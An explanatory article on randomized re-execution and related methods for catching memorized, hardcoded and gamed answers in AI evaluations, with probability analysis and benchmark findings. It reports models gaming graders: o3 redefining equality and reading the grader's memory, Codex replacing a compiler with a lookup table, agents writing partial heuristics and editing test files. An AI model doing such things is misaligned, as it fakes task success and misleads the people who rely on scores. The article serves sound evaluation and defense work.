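# Randomized re-execution: catching memorized and hardcoded answers in AI evaluations

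## What is randomized re-execution, and which kinds of cheating is it meant to stop?

Randomized re-execution is a method of grading AI systems in which an evaluator takes the program or other runnable work a system has submitted and runs it again under conditions the system could not have predicted. It addresses a weakness in many AI evaluations, which score a submission once, automatically, on fixed inputs. A good score then shows that the submission gave the expected outputs on those inputs, but not that it would give correct outputs on others.

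In an invented example, the task is to write a function that reports whether a whole number is prime, and the evaluator tests it on ten fixed numbers: 2, 9, 17, 21, 29, 51, 57, 61, 91 and 97. A working function tries to divide each number by smaller ones. A table that lists "prime" beside 2, 17, 29, 61 and 97 and "not prime" beside the rest gets the same perfect score without doing any arithmetic. The evaluator then runs both on ten numbers drawn at random from below one million. The working function passes, but the table fails because it has no entry for almost any number the evaluator might draw. Its author could patch it with a line that answers "not prime" for every number not in the table. About 92% of the numbers below a million are not prime, so the patched table would be right most of the time, and the evaluator would need more draws to catch it reliably.

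The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a submission passes. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. An artifact is a submission that someone can run again, such as a program, an exploit or an analysis script. A bare answer ("7,919 is prime") is not an artifact, because there is nothing to run. Re-execution means running the artifact again after the agent has finished, in an environment the evaluator controls. A perturbation is a change to the conditions of the rerun under which a genuine solution should still work, and each version of the task it produces is a variant. In the example, drawing new numbers is the perturbation, and each new set of ten is a variant. A false pass occurs when the grader accepts a submission that does not do the task, and a false rejection occurs when it fails one that does.

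*Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole code repositories from a specification, uses re-execution without randomization. The agent works in one container, a sealed software environment with its own files. After submission, the evaluation software copies the finished work into a fresh container, adds hidden tests (also called held-out tests) that the agent never saw, and records a pass or a fail. The agent cannot predict these tests, but they are the same for everyone, so they lose their value if they leak. Randomized re-execution avoids relying on a fixed list of tests by drawing new inputs, names or secrets for each rerun.

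### Rerunning an artifact, rerunning an agent, repeating a run

Evaluators run things more than once for several reasons, and it is easy to take one procedure for another.

Rerunning the same artifact under new conditions tests that artifact separately from the model's ability to produce another one. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) graded a single model output twice, once on the original task and once with every object in the task renamed. Because the model made only one attempt, chance variation between attempts cannot explain a difference between the two verdicts.

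Running an agent again on a changed task tests how it reaches its answers. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) does this with questions about gene expression, meaning which genes are active in which cells. In altered copies of the data, the cells and genes are scrambled, the gene in question is deleted, or its activity is moved to a different cell type. The relevant statistic was recomputed on every copy, so the right response to each was known before any agent started. An agent that answers from textbook knowledge and ignores the data will miss the change. The copies must differ from the original only in the intended change, which proved hard to ensure. During development, one agent used a file name left in a compressed file's header to work out that two genes had been swapped.

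Repeating an identical run measures noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real past bugs in open-source software. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributed about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts to run-to-run noise. Repetition gives error bars, but it can't detect the ten-entry table, which returns the same ten answers every time. Noise also matters when rerunning an agent on a changed task, because a drop of two or three points may be only noise.

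### What the evaluator can change

Every perturbation rests on an assumption about what should make no difference to a genuine solution, or what should make a predictable one.

A program given new inputs should produce new outputs that still match the specification, so the grader needs correct answers for inputs that nobody wrote down in advance. These answers usually come from a reference solution, the evaluator's own correct implementation. Without one, the grader can still check a relation between two runs. For example, a sine function must return the same value for x and π − x, for any x. The inputs must also distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give the example of ReLU, a function that returns zero for every negative number. A grader that draws only negative inputs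 cannot tell a correct ReLU from a program that always returns zero.

Renaming the objects in a task does not change its logic. In the task that Helff and colleagues used, the model reads descriptions of trains and must state a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, for example "A train is eastbound if it carries a red car." An answer like "Train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" only copies the labels, yet it passes a grader that checks only the labels. To catch such answers, the researchers apply a one-to-one renaming Φ to the objects, so that train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, while attributes such as "red" keep their names. The rule still sorts the trains correctly, but the list fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist. They define an output as a shortcut if it is correct on the original task T and incorrect on the renamed task T^Φ.

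A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the same seed produces the same "random" choices. A research finding should not depend on one seed or on the order of the rows in a data file, though its exact figures may change slightly. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tests research claims by rerunning the original code, and it varies both. But when AI agents generated the new cases for one statistical method, three of the four batches that upheld the claim reused a seed or row order already on record, so those reruns varied less than they appeared to.

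In security evaluations, an attacker usually proves success by retrieving a flag, a secret string that only a successful attack can read. The evaluator can plant a new flag before the rerun. A real exploit works with any flag, but a script that merely prints the old one fails. This check is a form of challenge-response, in which the evaluator issues a fresh, unpredictable value and the submission must act on it.

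A program should also work away from the machine where the agent wrote it. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), another benchmark of repositories built from scratch, the evaluators copy the code into a new container, run the agent's installation script and then start the hidden tests. Code that depends on a build cache or scratch file left over from development will fail. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026) discards the agent's container for the same reason and applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project.

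Finally, the evaluator can alter the submission itself. *PhysCodeGym* (2026) grades programs that reconstruct moving physical scenes. Suppose a ball strikes a target and moves it. The checker copies the scene, removes the contact between ball and target while keeping the ball's incoming motion, and reruns the simulation. The target should no longer react. If it moves as before, the program was playing back a motion rather than simulating a collision.

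### Seven ways to pass without doing the task

The gaming strategies that evaluators have documented fall mostly under seven names.

1. Memorized answer: the model recalls the answer from its training data. In OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every frontier model that the company tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks.
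2. Hardcoded output: the artifact stores expected results for known test inputs. The prime table does this, and so did Claude Sonnet 5.5 when it passed 39 of 180 deliberately impossible tasks by writing special cases into its code, a result from Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*.
3. Reused result: the artifact returns a result computed earlier, outside the measured run. One task from the nonprofit evaluator METR asks for a faster training script, and *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* points out that an agent can copy the already trained model and skip the training.
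4. Looked-up answer: the agent or its artifact obtains the answer from a file, the network or the reference solution. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that 63% of the successes of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a similar set of real bugs, retrieved the published fix.
5. Partial heuristic: the artifact follows a rule that is wrong in general but right on most inputs tested. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, describe programs that solve small inputs by brute force and return a fixed value for all large ones.
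6. Grader tampering: the submission changes the tests, the clock or the scoring code. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 redefined the equality operator so that the grader's comparison always came out true.
7. Test recognition: the submission detects the test conditions and behaves differently under them. Another o3 program took a shortcut when it could find the grader's stored answer and did the real computation when it could not.

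One submission can use several of these at once. The o3 program in the last example combined a looked-up answer, grader tampering and test recognition in one short function. It was supposed to be a fast routine for a graphics processor. According to METR, it searched the running grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the routine seemed to take almost no time. New inputs would not expose it, because it looks up the answer to whatever input arrives. A correctness check outside the grader would not expose it either, because the code does the work properly there.

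Rerunning a submission on new inputs can expose a hardcoded table, but a bug fix recalled from training data or copied from the web may be an excellent program that passes any number of reruns. To learn where the fix came from, the evaluator needs a transcript audit, in which people or a model review the steps the agent took to reach its submission. Jain got the 63% figure from an audit of this kind.

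Whether partial heuristics count as cheating is disputed. Gabor and colleagues class them as misaligned behavior but do not call them reward hacking, since a rough rule may be an honest best effort on a problem the model could not solve. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who relies on the score, because the program is wrong either way.

### When a pass counts as cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines cheating without reference to motive. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it, and so solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". According to NIST's *Background* page, a solution counts as cheating if it violates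 the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no written rule and regardless of whether the model understood, or should have understood, that it was unwelcome.

CAISI reports a case from its own logs in which the task was to take down a server by exploiting a specific software flaw. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, which was the effect the grader checked for. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the instructions had not told models to use the specified flaw. This is still cheating under the NIST definition, because the pass doesn't show whether GPT-4o could exploit the flaw.

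Other sources define cheating differently. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal and it is either out of scope for the task or forbidden by the rules. Its figures include failed attempts, and every model in its analysis made some. That definition suits someone who wants to know whether a model stays within its limits. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* uses "cheating" only for people who submit dishonest entries and calls the model's own exploits reward hacking. The NIST definition fits randomized re-execution best, because a rerun provides evidence about what an artifact does but not about what the model believed while writing it.

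A false pass can also occur without gaming. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. The agent passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because the benchmark includes impossible requests and the grader counts an empty response to them as correct.

### Why training encourages it

Reinforcement learning against automatic graders makes gaming more likely because it strengthens whatever the grader passes. The model makes many attempts at a task, the grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behavior more probable. If a hardcoded table passes, training reinforces writing tables just as it would reinforce writing correct code. This is called reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats it as a special kind of false pass and argues that the gap between what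 a grader checks and what people want widens as training goes on. The best evidence that the grader itself is responsible comes from Helff and colleagues, who trained two identical models on one kind of logic puzzle, using the same procedure and changing only the grader. The model whose grader checked labels learned to list the trains, and did so more as training continued, while the model whose grader renamed the objects hardly did so at all. Gaming also appears beyond these puzzles. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%, most steeply on coding tasks. The models earned no reward during those tests, so they presumably learned the behavior in training. However, AISI saw no clear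 trend between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of each developer's training matter a great deal.

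## How many random variants does it take to expose a cheat?

Suppose an evaluator can produce N equally likely variants of a task, and a cheating program stores the right answers for m of them. The program passes one random draw with probability m/N. If the evaluator makes k independent draws and one wrong answer means failure, the program passes with probability (m/N)^k. A program that stores answers for 90 of 100 variants passes 20 draws about 12% of the time and 44 draws about 1% of the time.

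The number of draws needed depends on p, the share of draws that the program gets wrong. For small p, the evaluator needs roughly 4.6/p draws to cut the chance of a false pass to 1% (4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100). That takes 44 draws if the program is wrong on 10% of them, 459 if it is wrong on 1%, and about 4,600 if it is wrong on one in a thousand. Exposing a crude table therefore takes far fewer random variants than exposing a program that fails only in rare cases.

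If N is small, the evaluator should avoid drawing the same variant twice. The 90-entry table passes a test of 20 different variants about 9.5% of the time, compared with 12% when repeats are allowed, and any 91 different variants must include one that it lacks. N is usually far too large for that guarantee, but a plain table then fails anyway because it can cover only a tiny fraction of the variants. A program with a default answer that is usually right is harder to catch.

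### The distribution matters as much as the number of draws

The patched prime table is almost the same as a program that always answers "not prime". About 7.85% of the integers below one million are prime, so that program passes ten uniform draws about 44% of the time. The evaluator would need 57 uniform draws to get its chance of passing below 1%. If each draw is instead a random prime or a random non-prime with equal probability, the program is wrong half the time and passes ten draws only about 0.1% of the time. Seven such draws are enough to get below 1%.

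Although the coin toss exposes one shortcut, it makes another harder to catch. A program that answers "prime" unless 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides the number is wrong on about 15% of uniform draws, mostly products of larger primes such as 11 × 13. It passes ten such draws about 20% of the time. Under the coin-toss scheme, it is wrong on only about 8% of draws, because it gets nearly every prime right, and it passes ten about 43% of the time.

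So p depends on both the program and the distribution, and an evaluator who doesn't know which shortcut to expect can't calculate it in advance. A reasonable defense is to mix several kinds of draw. If a third of the numbers are primes, a third are products of two primes above 7, and a third are drawn uniformly, each program is wrong at least a third of the time and passes ten draws no more than about 2% of the time. This still relies on the evaluator having thought of both shortcuts.

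### A check that works against every wrong answer

For some tasks a randomized check comes with a guarantee that covers every wrong submission, so the evaluator has no need to guess the shortcut. The classic case is a check of matrix multiplication that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. A program receives two n-by-n grids of numbers, A and B, and returns a grid C that should equal their product AB. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' check avoids this:

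1. Draw a column r of n entries, each 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two resulting columns differ.

A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The check misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the i-th. That entry is d times r_j, plus a sum that depends only on the other coin tosses. Whatever that sum is, the two possible values of r_j give totals that differ by d, so at most one total is zero. Each value has probability 1/2, so the check misses the error with probability at most 1/2. After k rounds with fresh columns, the chance of a false pass is at most 2^-k.

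Each round takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method, and a wrong product passes with a probability below one in a million. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* presents a version that draws the entries of r from the real numbers between 0 and 1, so a wrong product almost never passes. That version assumes exact arithmetic. With ordinary rounding, the two columns can differ slightly even when C is right, so a practical grader has to tolerate small differences.

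The guarantee holds no matter how many entries are wrong or how the submitter chose them, and it applies to a bare answer as well as to an artifact. But it depends on the evaluator drawing r after receiving C, because a submitter who knew that r_j would be 0 could fill column j of C with anything.

### Testing a program without a reference solution

Freivalds' method is an early example of what is now called program checking, an idea of Manuel Blum's that he and Kannan developed in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). In *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, Mori and Itoh describe program checking as an application of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover that it does not trust.

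*Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) gives Blum's original definition of a checker. It is an algorithm that takes a program P, an input I and a confidence parameter k, and may run P on other inputs too. With probability at least 1 − 2^-k, the checker must output "correct" if P is correct on every input, and "buggy" if P is wrong on I. If P is right on I but wrong on some other input, either output is acceptable.

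Any reference solution trivially satisfies this definition, since the checker can run it and compare answers. Kompella and Adleman therefore look for checkers that run much faster than any program that solves the problem. Comparing answers can also miss errors. Warmbrand (2003) points out in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that whoever writes a second program may well repeat a common mistake from the first, so both programs would give the same wrong answer.

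Kompella and Adleman's own checker is for modular exponentiation, the calculation behind RSA encryption, which means finding the remainder when a^b is divided by m. To check P's value for a^b, it picks a random exponent f, runs P to get a^f and a^(b+f), and tests whether the three answers satisfy the identity a^b · a^f = a^(b+f). If P's value for a^b is wrong and the other two are right, the test fails (for a prime m, with a below m; other moduli need more care). The check works only if P is right on most exponents, so the checker must first establish this. It tests small exponents directly and works up to larger ones, using P for the intermediate steps. The number of multiplications the checker needs grows with log log b and log log m, while the number needed by the fastest known way of computing the answer grows with log b.

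Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld studied a related problem, self-testing, where the goal is to estimate how often P is wrong on random inputs rather than to check whether it is right on one. Warmbrand's guide to their work starts with the simplest case, a program for the remainder of x after division by R. The tester draws two random numbers and checks that P's answer for their sum equals the sum of P's answers, apart from multiples of R. It also draws a random z and checks that moving from z to z + 1 raises the answer by one, again apart from multiples of R. Without this second check, a program that always returns zero would pass. That program also satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x), so an evaluator who relies on relations between outputs needs enough of them to determine the function.

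Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give bounds for testing without a reference solution when the function turns a string of bits into a single bit and should be linear. Such a function is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y, with addition modulo 2. The test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld draws x and y at random and checks this equation. If f disagrees with every linear function on at least a share δ of inputs, one round rejects it with probability at least 2δ/9. For δ = 10%, an evaluator needs 205 rounds to guarantee a false-pass rate below 1%. A sharper analysis, which the notes mention, raises the bound to δ and reduces the number of rounds to 44. This is the same number as with a reference solution, although each round takes three calls to f. Passing shows only that f is close to some linear function, which may not be the one the task asked for.

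Self-testing can also pass a heuristic that works on most inputs but not all. Warmbrand's tester for modular multiplication passes programs that are wrong on at most 1 input in 864 and fails those that are wrong on at least 1 in 16, both with high probability, but it guarantees nothing for error rates in between. A program that fails on one input in a thousand will usually pass, even if the inputs it gets wrong are the ones a user cares about.

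### Pairs of variants that need different answers

Many AI tasks have no convenient algebra, but an evaluator can often build two variants with different correct answers. In the gene-expression benchmark, the original data and an altered copy can form a pair that an agent cannot tell apart if it ignores the data. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) calculates how likely such an agent is to pass both variants.

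Suppose a system cannot distinguish two variants, and no reply is acceptable for both. If it always gives the same reply, it must fail at least one variant. If it randomizes, it can pass both by luck. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the probabilities that its reply is acceptable for the first and second variants. Both replies come from the same distribution, so λ₁ + λ₂ is at most 1. The chance of passing both is λ₁λ₂, which is at most 1/4 and equals 1/4 only when each probability is one half. If the evaluator runs each variant m times, the chance of passing every run is at most 4^-m, which is below 0.1% for m = 5.

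This works because the evaluator runs both variants in the pair. If the evaluator ran only one, chosen by coin toss, a system that always gave the correct answer to one of the variants would pass half the time.

Mahran states the result for an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends something and the system must return something the evaluator cannot distinguish from it. The proof needs only that the two variants share no acceptable replies and that the system's replies are independent. Independence matters because an agent that remembered its first reply could give the other one the second time, and would then pass both variants half the time. The bound also applies only to a pair of variants that the system confuses, and Mahran leaves open how many variants an evaluator would have to try to find such a pair. This search is much easier for a benchmark designer who already suspects a particular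 shortcut, such as ignoring the data.

### Draws must be unpredictable and independent

All these calculations fail if the submitter can predict the draws. A program then needs to store only the variants that will come up, so m/N is effectively 1. A large N does not prevent this by itself. If the evaluator's random number generator has only 65,536 possible seeds, it can produce at most 65,536 different sets of draws, and one table could hold the answers to all of them. A flag that follows a guessable pattern has the same weakness.

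Similar draws are less likely to expose a cheat than the same number of independent draws. Suppose that the evaluator picks one of the 100 variants at random and makes 44 lightly edited copies of it, and that the table's answer is right for all of the copies or none of them. The table passes 90% of the time, the same as with a single draw, compared with 1% for 44 independent draws. The reruns in *From Prose to Properties* that reused a seed or row order had a milder form of this problem.

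The proofs about checkers and self-testers also assume that P is a fixed function, so it gives the same answer to the same input regardless of what it has received before. A program that stores data between calls can violate this assumption by adjusting its later answers to fit its earlier ones. Restarting the program in a clean environment before every call prevents this.

### Reusing hidden tests gives them away

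A draw also loses its value when the evaluator reuses it, even if the submitter sees only the score. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in machine learning competitions, where participants submit predicted labels for a set of cases, receive a score and try again. A participant with unlimited tries and exact scores could work out every hidden label by changing one label at a time and checking whether the score rose or fell.

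A participant can inflate a score with far fewer attempts. On a test with 1,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, the participant could fill in 100 answer sheets by tossing coins. Each sheet would score close to 50%. The participant then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, which makes all 100 slightly better than chance on these cases, and takes a majority vote for each label. The combined sheet scores about 60%, but would still score 50% on new cases. With k sheets and n labels, the false gain grows roughly as the square root of k/n until it becomes large. Blum and Hardt likewise observed that the error of the scoring system at Kaggle, the largest competition platform at the time, grows with √k.

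Their remedy, the Ladder, withholds most of the feedback. It stores the participant's best error rate so far. If a new submission beats that rate by more than a set margin η, the Ladder releases the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times, so a participant rarely learns anything new, however many submissions there are. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error is then at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the Kaggle error by ten and this bound by about 1.26. Holding many accounts weakens the protection, because the number of hidden cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

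These results describe the worst case, and ordinary participants may do far less damage. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to real submissions from a Kaggle contest, it gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, because little overfitting had occurred. I think an AI agent that can submit thousands of times and is under pressure to raise its score is closer to the worst case.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a more general method for reusing hidden data. An analyst has free use of a training set but can access the hidden set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each quantity the analyst checks, Thresholdout compares its average on the two sets. If the averages are close, the analyst learns only that they agree, which is one bit of information. Otherwise, the analyst receives a value with random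 noise added. With n hidden cases, the analyst can safely ask a number of questions exponential in n, provided they overfit at most about n² times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) addresses that limit with a mechanism that returns only yes or no.

Dwork and colleagues also explain why brief feedback is safer. If the submitter's feedback so far fits into b bits, it can take at most 2^b forms, and the risk of a misleading result grows by at most that factor. Suppose a hidden test suite gives any submission written in advance a one-in-a-million chance of a false pass. If the grader reports pass or fail separately for ten tests, there are 1,024 possible reports, and the bound for the next submission rises to about one in a thousand. If the grader gives only an overall verdict and the submitter stops at the first pass, each new attempt can follow only an unbroken run of failures, so eleven attempts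 carry a total risk of at most eleven in a million.

Drawing new tests for every attempt removes the leak, because old scores carry no information about the new tests. A submitter can still pass by luck after enough attempts. A table with a 1% chance of passing per attempt has about a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts, so the evaluator has to limit the attempts or count them.

### More draws also fail more honest programs

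Every extra draw is another chance for a genuine solution to fail by accident, perhaps through a timeout or an unlucky random choice. An honest program that succeeds 99% of the time, independently on each run, passes 44 out of 44 reruns only about 64% of the time. The rule that cuts the table's chances to 1% also rejects more than a third of honest submissions of this kind. (How often real graders reject honest work is a matter for measurement.)

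The evaluator can allow a few failures, but a cheat is then more likely to pass the same number of variants. The figures below compare the honest program with the table that covers 90 of 100 variants.

| Draws | Failures the grader forgives | Honest program passes | Table passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0 | 64% | 1% |
| 44 | 1 | 93% | 6% |
| 44 | 2 | 99% | 17% |
| 100 | 3 | 98% | 0.8% |

With 44 draws, forgiving another failure makes both the honest program and the cheat more likely to pass. Only more draws can reduce both the chance of failing the honest program and the chance of passing the cheat. With 100 draws and three forgiven failures, each chance is below 2%. This works because the honest program fails on 1% of draws and the cheat on 10%. If the cheat failed as rarely as the honest program, counting failures could not tell them apart.

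Programs meant to produce random output need a different comparison, since no single output is right or wrong. Fixing the random seed does not solve this. In *Grading and Clustering Student Programs That Produce Probabilistic Output*, Kim, Geathers and Piech show six correct programs for the same small assignment that behave differently under the same seed because they call the random functions in a different order or use different libraries. Their grader, StochasticGrade, compares a sample of the student's outputs with a sample from the reference solution and rejects the program if the gap is too large to be due to chance.

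The instructor chooses the acceptable false rejection rate α in advance, and StochasticGrade divides it among successive tests. In one configuration, it tests the first 400 outputs at a rate of α/64, the first 1,600 at α/32, and so on up to 409,600 at α/2. These rates add up to slightly less than α, so the overall false rejection rate stays within the limit. A badly wrong program fails within the first few hundred outputs, and only subtle errors require the large samples. Kim and colleagues advise instructors to set the maximum sample size by finding how many outputs it takes to reliably reject the wrong program that most resembles the correct one.

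## Do hidden tests catch hardcoded programs?

Hidden tests catch a program that only stores the answers to the visible tests. They are less reliable against partial heuristics and programs that combine stored answers with working code. Genuine attempts at a solution can also fail hidden tests, so a failure does not prove cheating.

Usually, the agent receives a task description and a set of visible tests, which it can run any number of times. When it submits, the evaluator copies the program into a clean environment, runs the hidden tests there and compares the scores on the visible and hidden tests. Hardcoding is still common enough to be worth looking for. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists it among the ways modern agents often cheat.

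### A strict design

*Zero2Repo* gives the agent no tests. For each of its 17 tasks, the agent receives a product description, a list of the functions and commands the software must offer, and an empty workspace. The agent can write its own tests, but it cannot reach code-hosting sites or install the open-source project the task is based on. After submission, the hidden tests go into a fresh container with no network connection, and the agent never learns the results. Files outside the workspace, globally installed packages and environment variables do not carry over into that container.

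Hidden tests can still be flawed, so the evaluators check them too. A reference solution must pass the whole suite. The evaluators then deliberately damage a working solution, replace it with an empty shell or add a forbidden shortcut, and the suite must reject every such version. Such reviews found one suite that accepted a program that broke a stated rule against input and output. They also found that a set of preinstalled tools contained the original project, which a submission could have called to get the right answers.

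Agents in *Zero2Repo* see no tests, so they have no expected outputs to store, and most of their failures are probably honest mistakes. The evaluators ran 18 combinations of model and agent software once on each task. Of the 121 submissions that failed at least one hidden test, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests, and one passed 387 of 388. Failing a few hidden tests is therefore normal for capable agents, even when they can't see any tests.

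### What hidden tests caught in EvilGenie

Gabor and colleagues instead made cheating easy in EvilGenie, which uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder that held the problem, a solution template, a file of test inputs with their expected outputs, and the script that ran the tests. It could read and edit everything there. The researchers withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

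Nine of the problems are ambiguous because their tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. The researchers reported these separately from the other 145. They ran three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. People reviewed every submission flagged by the hidden tests, a check for edited test files, or any of five model judges. The table gives the number of submissions of each kind, calculated from the published percentages.

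| Outcome | Codex, 145 unambiguous | Claude Code, 145 unambiguous | Gemini CLI, 145 unambiguous | Codex, 9 ambiguous | Claude Code, 9 ambiguous | Gemini CLI, 9 ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 112 | 61 | 85 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest but wrong | 31 | 51 | 54 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hardcoded output | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Partial heuristic | 1 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Changed the test files | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
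| Deleted the test files | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini CLI deleted test files only after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up.

On the unambiguous problems, none of the hardcoded programs the agents wrote passed the hidden tests. This evidence is weak because there were only four such programs, and two had already failed the visible tests, leaving only two for the hidden tests to catch.

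Partial heuristics did better. Of Claude Code's 30 partial heuristics, 24 failed the visible tests, three passed those but failed a hidden one, and three passed everything. The hidden tests were a random sample from the same suite as the visible ones, so they missed the same kinds of errors. There were also few of them, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of such tests still passes ten of them about 35% of the time.

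Four honest programs also passed all the visible tests but failed one hidden test each, three because their algorithm was too slow and one because it missed an unusual case. In total, nine programs on the unambiguous problems passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one: two hardcoded programs, three heuristics and these four. An evaluator who treated all nine as cheating would have been wrong about the four honest programs.

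On the ambiguous problems, three of the nine hardcoded programs passed the hidden tests, one from each agent. Gabor and colleagues say that agents often write an ordinary algorithm and add stored answers for particular tests. On a new input, the program runs the algorithm, which may well be right. Some ambiguous problems make hardcoding almost unavoidable because the grader accepts only one arbitrary choice of many valid answers.

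Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models in a shared agent framework, using a GPT-5 judge instead of hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for its gaming on unambiguous problems. Later Anthropic reasoning models gamed less, but gaming showed no clear trend over time across all developers.

### Model judges did better on short programs

A model judge in EvilGenie reads the problem statement and the final program and decides whether the program is an honest attempt, a heuristic or a hack. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 found every hack that people had confirmed and raised one false alarm. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes on these problems, while the much older GPT-3.5 missed four hacks. On the nine ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two hacks and raised two false alarms, though most of these cases were debatable.

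A judge can spot hardcoding in programs that fail the visible tests, which a comparison of scores ignores, and can recognize a heuristic that happens to pass every test. But the comparison of methods covers only 12 confirmed hacks, and people only spot-checked the submissions that no method flagged, so a hack that every method missed would probably have counted as honest. Contest programs are also short. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks that no honest program can pass, found that judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, where the code is spread across a whole project.

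Hidden tests usually cost less than a judge, and a program cannot pass them by including instructions to approve it. Gabor and colleagues suggest running hidden tests first in large studies and sending only the suspicious programs to a judge. This saves money but misses heuristics that pass every test and hardcoded programs that fail the visible tests.

### The gap in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests on much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference solution, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each visible test checks one feature, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a single hidden query may do all three. The hidden tests are therefore harder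 than the visible ones by design, unlike those in EvilGenie.

The measure is the gap between two pass rates:

Δ = s_val − s_test

Here s_val is the share of visible tests the program passes, and s_test is the share of hidden tests it passes. A program that passes every visible test and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method that chose which draft to improve next. Large gaps were more common on larger projects. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

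The clearest case of cheating came from a task to build a compiler for the C programming language. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, recorded their outputs, and wrote a 2,900-line table that matched a fingerprint of each program to its output. Its "compiler" looked up each input program in the table and produced code that printed the recorded output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

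Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search method discarded this working program in favor of the useless table because the table scored higher on the visible tests, even though the compiler scored higher on the hidden ones.

### How much of the gap is cheating?

A positive gap can come from gaming or from bugs in an honest program. Zhao and colleagues argue that any positive gap reflects gaming, because the hidden tests check only what the specification requires and a program that meets it should pass both suites. That is true of a correct program, but an honest program with bugs may not meet the specification.

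Suppose every feature of a database works on its own, but any two features have a 10% chance of clashing, independently of the other pairs. The database passes every visible test. A query that combines three features involves three pairs and works 73% of the time. A query that combines four features involves six pairs and works only 53% of the time, so the gap is 47 points without any gaming. Larger systems have more features that can clash, so ordinary bugs alone could make the gap grow with code size.

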